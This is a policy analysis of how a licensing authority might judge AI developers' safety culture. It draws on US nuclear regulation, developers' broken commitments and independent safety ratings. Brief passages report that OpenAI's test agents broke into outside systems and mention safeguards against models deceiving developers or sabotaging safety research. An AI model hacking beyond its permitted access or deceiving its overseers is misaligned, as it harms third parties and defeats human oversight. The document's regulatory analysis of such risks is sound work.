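- In April 2000 workers found rust-red deposits on the lid. They washed off what they could, and the plant restarted.
- In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC pressed operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.
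- In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten through the steel beside it. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

NRC inspectors knew about the clogged filters and had access to a report on the deposits found in 2000, but did not connect them. The agency's inspector general later concluded that staff had agreed to the February date largely to save FirstEnergy money, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

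Investigators identified weak safety culture as the root cause of the problems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, according to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an internal NRC study. An NRC task force also found that the agency's own checks on whether staff could raise concerns had missed the problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse as a plant with a "chilled" work environment, where managers ignore or even punish workers who report problems.

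The case suggests that inspectors may be able to judge a company without testing its product. Nobody had measured the hole before March 2002, but an inspector who asked which safety jobs managers had postponed more than once would have found the work on the openings among them. The inspector would still have had to distinguish that delay from many harmless ones.

### What the NRC expects but cannot enforce

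The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits: leaders who show commitment to safety, prompt handling of problems, personal accountability, careful work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, good communication, mutual respect and a questioning attitude.

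The NRC cannot enforce the statement, and did not write the traits for use in inspections. In the statement, the agency promises that it "will not monitor or trend values", which it leaves to the companies, though it can monitor their performance. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the agency for calling culture important without requiring anyone to have a good one. One part of culture is legally binding, because federal rules forbid employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC can also consider an applicant's character when it licenses a plant, but that is a separate test.

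The NRC's commissioners had set these limits in 2004, when they told staff to pay more attention to culture. They rejected both a binding rule and a routine culture inspection, and told staff to rely on what inspectors saw rather than survey plant workers. As a result, inspectors infer culture from mistakes. There was a reasonable case for caution, because a company can't easily tell whether it is complying with an order to have good values.

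### From an inspector's finding to a culture assessment

If an inspector learns that a worker repaired a pump without an approved work order, the inspector records a finding, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades its importance to safety as Green (very low), White, Yellow or Red (high). The inspector also records whether the main cause lay in one of three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, finding and fixing problems, or the freedom of staff to raise concerns. Until 2026 inspectors chose among 23 narrower labels, called cross-cutting aspects.

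The NRC counts these findings twice a year, each time over the previous 12 months. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual issued in May, sets out when the agency acts:

| What the NRC finds | What it does about culture |
|---|---|
| 20 findings on human performance, or 12 on fixing problems, in 12 months | Records a "theme" in its letter to the plant |
| The same theme in three consecutive letters | Opens a "cross-cutting issue" |
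| The same issue in the next letter | May ask the plant for a culture assessment, usually an independent one |
| One Yellow finding | May ask for an independent assessment if the plant overlooked a culture problem that contributed |
| Two Yellow findings or one Red | Expects an outside assessment, and either makes its own or validates the outside one |

A plant whose staff kept making small mistakes could therefore run for two and a half years, from the first month counted, before the NRC asked for a culture assessment. The agency reacts faster when workers are afraid to speak up. One finding that several of them are afraid is enough for a theme, although the NRC then allows more time for improvement before it opens an issue.

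McKenna's team used data from 2007 to 2021 to test whether the counts predict which plants under the lightest level of oversight will need closer oversight the next year. Of the plants with at least 14 human-performance findings in a year, 42% did, compared with 18% of the others. Of those with at least six findings on fixing problems, 43% did, compared with 17% of the others.

The warning is useful but weak, since more than half of the flagged plants had no such trouble the next year. It may also have little to do with culture. Inspectors attach a cultural cause to about 80% of Green findings, so the plants with many cultural causes are mostly those with many findings. Plants with many small faults may go on to have larger ones.

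The NRC has been less successful at getting plants to act on the warnings. McKenna's team rated the programme only partly effective at the lighter levels of oversight, where early action would help most. It rated the full assessments of the worst performers highly effective, because none of the five plants assessed this way since 2006 had relapsed. But that is only five plants, and two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, had closed permanently by 2019.

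### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since moved away from McKenna's main recommendations. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed cutting the number of labels from 23 to three, because inspectors spent too much time making a subjective choice among them. Congress had asked the agency to be more efficient, and an executive order had told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the commissioners approved the change in January.

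A drawback of the simpler labels is that six findings with the same narrow label are no longer enough for a theme. Only the totals of 20 and 12 now count. Plants had already become less likely to reach those totals. The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how it screened them. Gavrilas reports that the agency opened only two cross-cutting issues in the decade after it raised the thresholds in 2015. NRC staff concluded that plants were correcting themselves, but some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high. The commissioners have told staff to reconsider them.

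The January decision also changed how White findings affect a plant's level of oversight. Before 2015, two in the same area of safety raised oversight to a level at which the NRC could examine safety culture for itself. From 2015 it took three. McKenna's team warned that this had left a gap, and wanted inspectors to be able to examine culture earlier. One plant had three White findings within four years and then a Yellow one. Under the new rules, no number of White findings is enough for the NRC to examine culture for itself, and those that a plant discovers itself do not count towards its level of oversight.

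In March the commissioners scaled back the team inspection of how plants find and fix problems. It will take place every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Yet Gavrilas had named this inspection as a possible substitute if the agency stopped counting cultural causes. An NRC staff paper estimated that the changes together would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%, the largest change since the oversight process began in 2000.

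The NRC did adopt a milder form of one of McKenna's proposals. Its procedure for checking whether staff are afraid to speak up, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*, now lets inspectors look at other cultural traits too.

The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's good safety record, and each site will keep at least two resident inspectors. One NRC commissioner wrote that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program", although McKenna's team had described its cultural part as deliberately proactive. An AI authority would need early warnings more than the NRC does, because it would have no long safety record to justify waiting for serious findings.

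### Regulators and peers who look more directly

Canada's nuclear regulator requires power plants to assess their own safety culture at least every five years. The Dutch central bank goes further and assesses the culture of the banks it supervises. Since about 2011 it has employed organisational psychologists, who survey staff, interview executives and sit in on board meetings. They might tell a board that its directors stop asking questions once the chief executive has spoken. This method can reveal a problem before it causes a loss, but most published evidence that it works comes from the central bank itself.

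The American nuclear industry also inspects itself. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise insurance costs. Reviewers from other plants know what good work looks like, and every utility has a reason to care about the worst performer, since an accident anywhere would hurt them all. But INPO's regular visits to Davis-Besse did not uncover the corrosion.

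AI developers would also suffer from a rival's disaster, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, which most utilities had less reason to do. Anthropic would be reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers watch its training runs. An AI authority could instead recruit former employees and academics as reviewers and bar them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards.

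### What a survey of nuclear workers found

The best test of whether staff opinions are related to plant performance is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), by two NRC researchers and one from INPO. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed workers at 63 sites, or 97% of the American plants then operating. They invited 6,333 people, of whom 48% responded, and kept 2,876 usable responses. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with plant performance in 2010 and 2011.

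In the table, a negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Findings on fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
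| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Nearly all the correlations point the expected way, which would be surprising if the survey measured nothing, but they are modest. A correlation of −0.30 means the survey accounts for about 9% of the variation between sites, and with only 63 sites the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to −0.5. Some results also varied between years. Better ratings for training went with fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but the correlation was close to zero in 2011 (−0.09).

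It is also unclear whether weak safety culture caused the poor performance. Workers might have rated their plant's culture lower because its reactor had shut down unexpectedly that spring. Bad management could also have caused both low scores one year and poor performance the next. None of the performance measures is a nuclear accident, so the study links culture only to minor problems and does not show whether those problems lead to disaster.

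Questions about workers' own responsibility for safety were the least useful. Almost everyone agreed that raising concerns was part of their job, with an average score of 6.5 out of 7, so the answers barely distinguished one site from another. Questions about whether colleagues promptly reported problems were much more useful. Sites that scored high on these had fewer complaints to the NRC in both years, perhaps because staff could get problems fixed without going to the regulator.

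### Gathering the same evidence at an AI developer

An AI authority could run a confidential survey of a developer's entire technical staff every year, since it would not have to copy the NRC's rule against surveys. The survey could ask mostly about events. "Did a deadline cut short a test you thought necessary?" is a better question than "Is safety important here?" The authority should collect the answers itself and withhold results for any team of fewer than about ten people, because their manager could guess who wrote what. It should also report managers' answers separately, because *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always rate safety culture higher than the people doing the work.

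Interviews would help explain the scores. The authority should choose whom to interview, include contractors and recent leavers, and keep managers and company lawyers out of the room. NRC guidance for the agency's own culture assessments is a starting point, since under it assessors judge values by whether a company's policies and processes give safety issues the attention they deserve.

When examiners trace a past release through the company, they could also find out what happened over the following year to the people who had argued for delay. If they lost their teams or computing budgets, their colleagues will have noticed. Examiners could also ask for a list of all safety work that managers had postponed at least twice, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

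Finally, staff need a way to report concerns directly to the authority, and the licence should forbid any contract that stops them. The authority could compare these reports with the ones that California law already requires developers to collect through anonymous channels. Many internal reports and few external ones may be a good sign, because staff who take their concerns straight to the government probably don't trust the company to handle them.

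### The testimony of autumn 2026

Employees of the two leading American developers have recently spoken publicly about culture. *AISN #81* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. An examiner would need to separate these two warnings. The first is about the technology, and employees who are content to stay may share it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk. The second is about how the companies behave, and the examiner would ask which decisions Coxon based it on.

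David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. "Broken" is Robinson's conclusion, but examiners could look for evidence of it, because a bad culture would leave traces in work like his. They could read successive drafts of each report, see who had asked for changes, and interview the people who still write the reports. They could test OpenAI's reply by asking which releases it had slowed, who had asked for each delay, and how long each one lasted.

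In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

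"Many" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and a survey would show which. It would still be unclear how to interpret the number. Staff who argue openly about whether to release a model show the questioning attitude that the NRC wants, and the silence at Davis-Besse was worse. It matters more whether these employees had told their managers first, and what the managers did. If they had gone to a reporter because nobody inside would listen, the authority should be much more worried.

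### Biased samples and coached answers

People who resign in public or talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical of a developer's staff, and a survey can be just as misleading if the staff who answer it are unrepresentative. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 think that managers ignore safety. In both cases below, 480 of the 1,000 answer the survey, the same 48% response rate that Morrow and colleagues had.

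| | Worried staff who answer | Other staff who answer | Worried share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried staff are eager to be heard | 160 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 33% |
| Worried staff fear exposure | 40 of 200 | 440 of 800 | 8% |

The true figure is 20%, and the authority could not tell from the responses which case applied. It could reduce the problem by making participation a licence condition for the company, giving staff paid time to answer, and contacting a random sample of non-respondents.

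Resignations also bias the surveys. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about safety and 50 of them resign, the worried share falls from 20% to about 16%, and the next survey looks better even though nobody has fixed anything. The authority should survey employees for a year or two after they leave and add their answers to the company's record.

Companies will also prepare their staff. A developer could circulate suggested answers or remind everyone before the survey that a bad result might delay the licence. Many AI employees own shares in their company, so they have more to lose from a delay than a typical plant worker had. Coaching works best on general questions, so an examiner will be harder to fool if they ask five people separately what happened at a particular meeting and then read the messages those people sent that day.

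### No accident record to calibrate against

The NRC can relate its evidence about safety culture to decades of shutdowns, equipment failures and human errors at dozens of similar plants. It also has models that estimate how much closer a failure brought a reactor to a meltdown. An AI authority would have no agreed way to estimate how close an incident came to catastrophe, and there would be too few developers for it to repeat the study of the 63 sites.

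Within a company, the authority could check whether teams with poor survey scores have more security lapses, skipped tests or late incident reports. A sharp fall in one team's score from one year to the next would also be worth investigating. After several years, these comparisons would show whether the survey predicts minor failures, as such surveys partly did in nuclear power, but not what score makes a developer unfit for a licence.

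The authority should therefore use a poor score as a reason to inspect more closely, and base penalties on what examiners find. Examiners who learn that a manager removed a bad result from a safety report, or punished the tester who found it, can tell that something is wrong without a calibrated survey.

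## Weighing a developer's record of kept and broken commitments

An authority would need years to calibrate staff surveys, but it could start checking a developer's public promises on its first day. The leading companies have been making such promises since 2023, mostly in writing. It is harder to decide how much a broken promise should count against a company applying for a licence. American nuclear regulators faced a similar question in the 1980s.

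### The character test in nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask for information about "the character of the applicant" as well as its finances and technical skill. The NRC examined the character of Houston Lighting & Power in detail when the utility was building the South Texas Project, a pair of reactors near the Gulf coast. Investigators reported in 1980 that workers had intimidated the site's quality inspectors and that the utility had left too much to its contractor, Brown & Root. According to an NRC staff memorandum, the Commission told its licensing board that September to hold an early hearing on the utility's managerial competence and corporate character.

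The Commission split the inquiry in two. The board first had to judge the utility's record as if nothing had been repaired, asking whether the utility had made false statements, which rules it had broken, how far it had abdicated responsibility to the contractor, and whether it had stayed informed about the work. The board then had to ask whether the utility's later repairs were enough. This sequence makes it harder for an applicant to talk only about its improvements.

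In March 1984 the board found no basis "at this time" for concluding that the utility lacked the necessary character. The utility had replaced Brown & Root by then, but according to an appeal document held by the NRC, the board had not yet heard evidence on a consultant's study of the contractor's engineering. The board finished in 1986, and the NRC's operating licence for the first reactor cites its decisions.

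In its brief, a local group called Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power complained that the board had counted a false statement against the utility's character only if the utility made it deliberately and knew it was false. The board's rule was reasonable, since an honest mistake is better evidence of incompetence than of bad character. But executives can avoid lying knowingly by staying uninformed, so an authority that adopts the rule should also ask, as the board did, whether managers kept themselves informed.

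The plant's later history suggests that a regulator should keep checking a repair after accepting it. After a conference in 1996, the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* proposed fines of $200,000 over two cases of contractors discriminating against employees who had engaged in legally protected activities, which include raising safety concerns. The contractors were new, but the fault resembled the one from 1980. A single plant can't, however, show whether findings about character predict anything.

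An AI authority could take five factors from this history: how serious a failure was, whether the company intended it, whether it disclosed it, what it did to repair the damage, and how long ago the failure happened. For the last factor, the authority would do better to ask whether the same people and procedures are still in place than to copy the European Central Bank's practice of ignoring most findings after five years. The industry's first major promises to a government date from July 2023, so a five-year cutoff would be little help.

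A failure that a developer has corrected should count for less, but it should still count. After xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that stopping does not mean "you get a pass on what you did", according to DZRH's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

### Promises too vague to break

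In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company had met it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

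The leading developers could therefore point to public evidence for most of what they had promised. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking a promise, because the companies had mostly promised to do things, not to publish evidence of having done them. Some security measures are better kept secret, so an authority that could read the confidential documents might score weight security very differently. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies that made no images or audio still got credit for watermarking, and Meta got the point for protecting children although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection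 of some abuse.

Some of the commitments were worded too loosely to score consistently. The companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Google and Inflection earned that point and OpenAI did not, but nobody had defined "empowering", so it would be unfair to call OpenAI's result a breach. Partly because of such loose wording, the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their 480 decisions. An authority should leave promises like this out of a company's record and ask the company to restate them in a form an examiner can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

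A commitment can be unclear even when it includes a number. Also in July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It gave the work to a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work into its wider research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. That summer, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company.

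These are different promises. The first covered one field of research and a fixed quantity of computing. If OpenAI's computing power has since grown tenfold, 20% of the July 2023 amount is 2% of what it has now. Altman's version covers far more kinds of work and may apply to a much larger total. Public accounts have since made the terms even vaguer. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a litigant asks the company to reinstate a commitment of "20 percent of resources", without mentioning a date or a fixed amount.

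The four years end in July 2027 under the original wording, so OpenAI could still keep the promise, although the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists. An authority could determine much of whether OpenAI has kept it from the company's internal records of which teams used its computers. The authority would first have to decide what counts as alignment research, because training a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests could, if counted, make up most of the total.

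### Missed dates and late reports

Sixteen companies made firmer promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in time. Mistral AI was among the signatories that missed the deadline. xAI published a draft on the day the French summit opened, said it applied only to future models, and promised a final version within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, more than three months late. In July, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published the report in August.

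Google's best-known lapse was shorter. The White House commitments called for a public report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but published no safety report until 16 April, and that report was only six pages long. A fuller version followed on 28 April. Google justified the delay by saying the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

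Google was three weeks late if "release" means the day the public can use a model, but early if it means general availability, which came in June. The first reading fits the purpose of a safety report better, because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one. OpenAI made a related argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not a frontier model. An authority could end these disputes by requiring the report on the first day that anyone outside the company can use a model, whatever the company calls it.

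### When a company changes the promise

All developers' frameworks allow amendments, so a company that rewrites its framework and then follows the new version has not broken a commitment. The changes still belong in its record. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. That September, Google did the opposite on persuasion and added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers.

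Anthropic's revisions show why timing matters. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by insiders who already had access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. Anthropic listed the change in its policy's public change log. It also exceeded one of its requirements by applying the stricter set of safeguards to the model as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. An examiner would want to know whether Anthropic could have met the old security standard on the release date.

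In February 2026 Anthropic made a bigger change. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It replaced that promise with a narrower one, to consider delay if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant, and added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. That may be true, but it was equally foreseeable in 2023, when the promise helped Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic was free to amend its own policy, but it had also promised governments at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control, and it would have to explain to an authority how the new policy fits with that commitment.

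California's SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, as the National Law Review notes. A company could therefore change a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new threshold four weeks later. To distinguish this from a breach that the company covered up afterwards, an authority would need dated internal versions of the framework and a record of who approved each one.

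### Alleged breaches of California's law

SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding from January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. The most detailed public checking so far has come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

Its first accusation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project said this rating triggered safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods,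 and that this one could not. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. According to the model's system card (OpenAI's safety report), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" cybersecurity threshold but applied the safeguards for that level anyway. It also had no definitive test of long-term independence, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. An authority could ask when OpenAI's staff first adopted the narrower reading. An email from before the model was tested would support the company's account, whereas one from the week of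 the launch would suggest that someone was looking for a way around the rule.

The second accusation is simpler and concerns a new framework for complying with the law that OpenAI published in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model on four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that no tiers appeared in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the later models under its older framework, which does not cover loss of control, one of the four risks. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

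Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out of the reports, or never assigned them. Either might break the law, which also requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. But skipping the assessment would be much worse than failing to report it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's test agents broke into outside systems. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies. Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety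 since the summer.

Disclosure may matter most to a licensing authority here. Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. These are one side's allegations. An examiner would check what each subpoena demanded and by when, since the state sued less than seven weeks after serving the one announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A licensing authority could deal with an incomplete answer more simply, by declining to process the application until the list arrived.

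### Two lapses compared

The five factors distinguish the late Gemini report from the missing OpenAI tiers, although in both cases a company released a model without a document that people expected.

| | Google: late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI: missing risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | One model, three weeks without a report; a voluntary promise | Three releases; a binding framework; one missing category was loss of control |
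| Intent | A deliberate choice, based on calling the release experimental | Unknown |
| Disclosure | The gap was obvious, and Google explained it | A watchdog found the gap; OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned tiers |
| Repair | Short report after 22 days, fuller one after 34 | None by mid-September 2026 |
| Age in December 2026 | 20 months | About three months since the latest release |

Google's lapse should count very little against it by now, unless later releases show the same pattern. Several late reports in a row would suggest that the company launches models before its safety staff have finished writing the reports, which is a management problem even if each delay is short.

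For OpenAI, the authority would ask for the tier assignments for all three models, with the files' creation dates. If staff assigned the tiers before each release, the company's lapse was a failure to publish, which it could fix in a day. If nobody assigned them, OpenAI wrote a legally binding procedure and ignored it three times, and the authority should ask which executive was responsible. The worst finding would be that somebody wrote the tiers after the Midas Project complained and presented them as older, because that would show dishonesty towards a regulator. The authority could establish from the files which of these happened, but not whether a tier was correct.

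### Would penalties teach companies to promise nothing?

Voluntary promises raise the same problem as the two invented Illinois frameworks, where the developer that promised less got the better audit, because a company that has promised nothing has a perfect record. OpenAI faced the complaint about tiers because it had published a framework with tiers. Anthropic drew criticism for abandoning a promise to stop training, though most of its rivals had never made that promise so clearly. Making a licence depend on such records would strengthen the incentive to promise less, since California's present penalties are small compared with being denied a licence. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

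The usual reply is to make the most important promises compulsory. If every licensed developer had to publish a safety report on the day of release, assess the risk of losing control of its models, and tell the authority before weakening a threshold, a company could not avoid having a record by making no promises. These duties would also weaken Kaplan's argument about competitors, at least for competitors under the same law.

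OpenAI has moved towards this position. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is a reason to examine what a proposed duty would cost smaller companies, but a poor reason to reject a duty that would have applied to OpenAI's own incidents that summer.

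Minimum duties solve only part of the problem, because a company could still meet them and promise nothing more. The authority should therefore treat broken voluntary promises as leniently as small, promptly reported lapses from a strict framework. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. Missing a voluntary target should count very little against a developer that warns the authority beforehand, explains why and sets a new date, but considerably more against one that waits for a watchdog to notice. If a developer has promised nothing beyond the legal minimum, the authority should treat its record as a lack of evidence, rather than as evidence that it keeps its commitments.

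## Using independent ratings of AI developers

Several independent groups already publish grades for AI developers. These grades could save a short-staffed licensing authority work, but only if it knows what each one measures.

### How the main ratings work

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps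 individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C was unanimous or the average of an A and an F.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, if its coverage is exemplary. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The researchers set the weights within each group and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

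Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 11%. These scores predate the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) covered 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney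 each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

A high score here is weak evidence of fitness for a frontier licence. IBM does not build the most capable models, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that also sell to consumers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that these business-focused companies averaged about five times as many points as the rest on the part of the index about how companies build their models. The most likely reason is that business customers ask for this information.

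AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5% in July 2025, but he has not updated it since September 2025. A newer tracker rates models instead of companies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. Such a tracker depends entirely on evaluation results, so it would not help an authority that wanted other kinds of evidence.

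### How the grades have moved

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and five other companies a D+ or lower. The table shows the three editions since then, beginning with the summer 2025 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
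| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

The top three have kept their order, but the grades lower down are unstable. DeepSeek rose from F to D in five months and fell back to F seven months later. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index, because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI's fall probably has more to do with its conduct. It got an F for current harms, where reviewers cited sexualised images of real people, and for the first time since the index began, it did not return the survey.

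SaferAI's scores have moved much less. Between July and December 2025, none of its scores for the five companies also in the index changed by more than two percentage points. A rating of documents should be steady while the documents stay the same, but it also can't reflect changes in a company's behaviour.

### Anthropic's grade, taken apart

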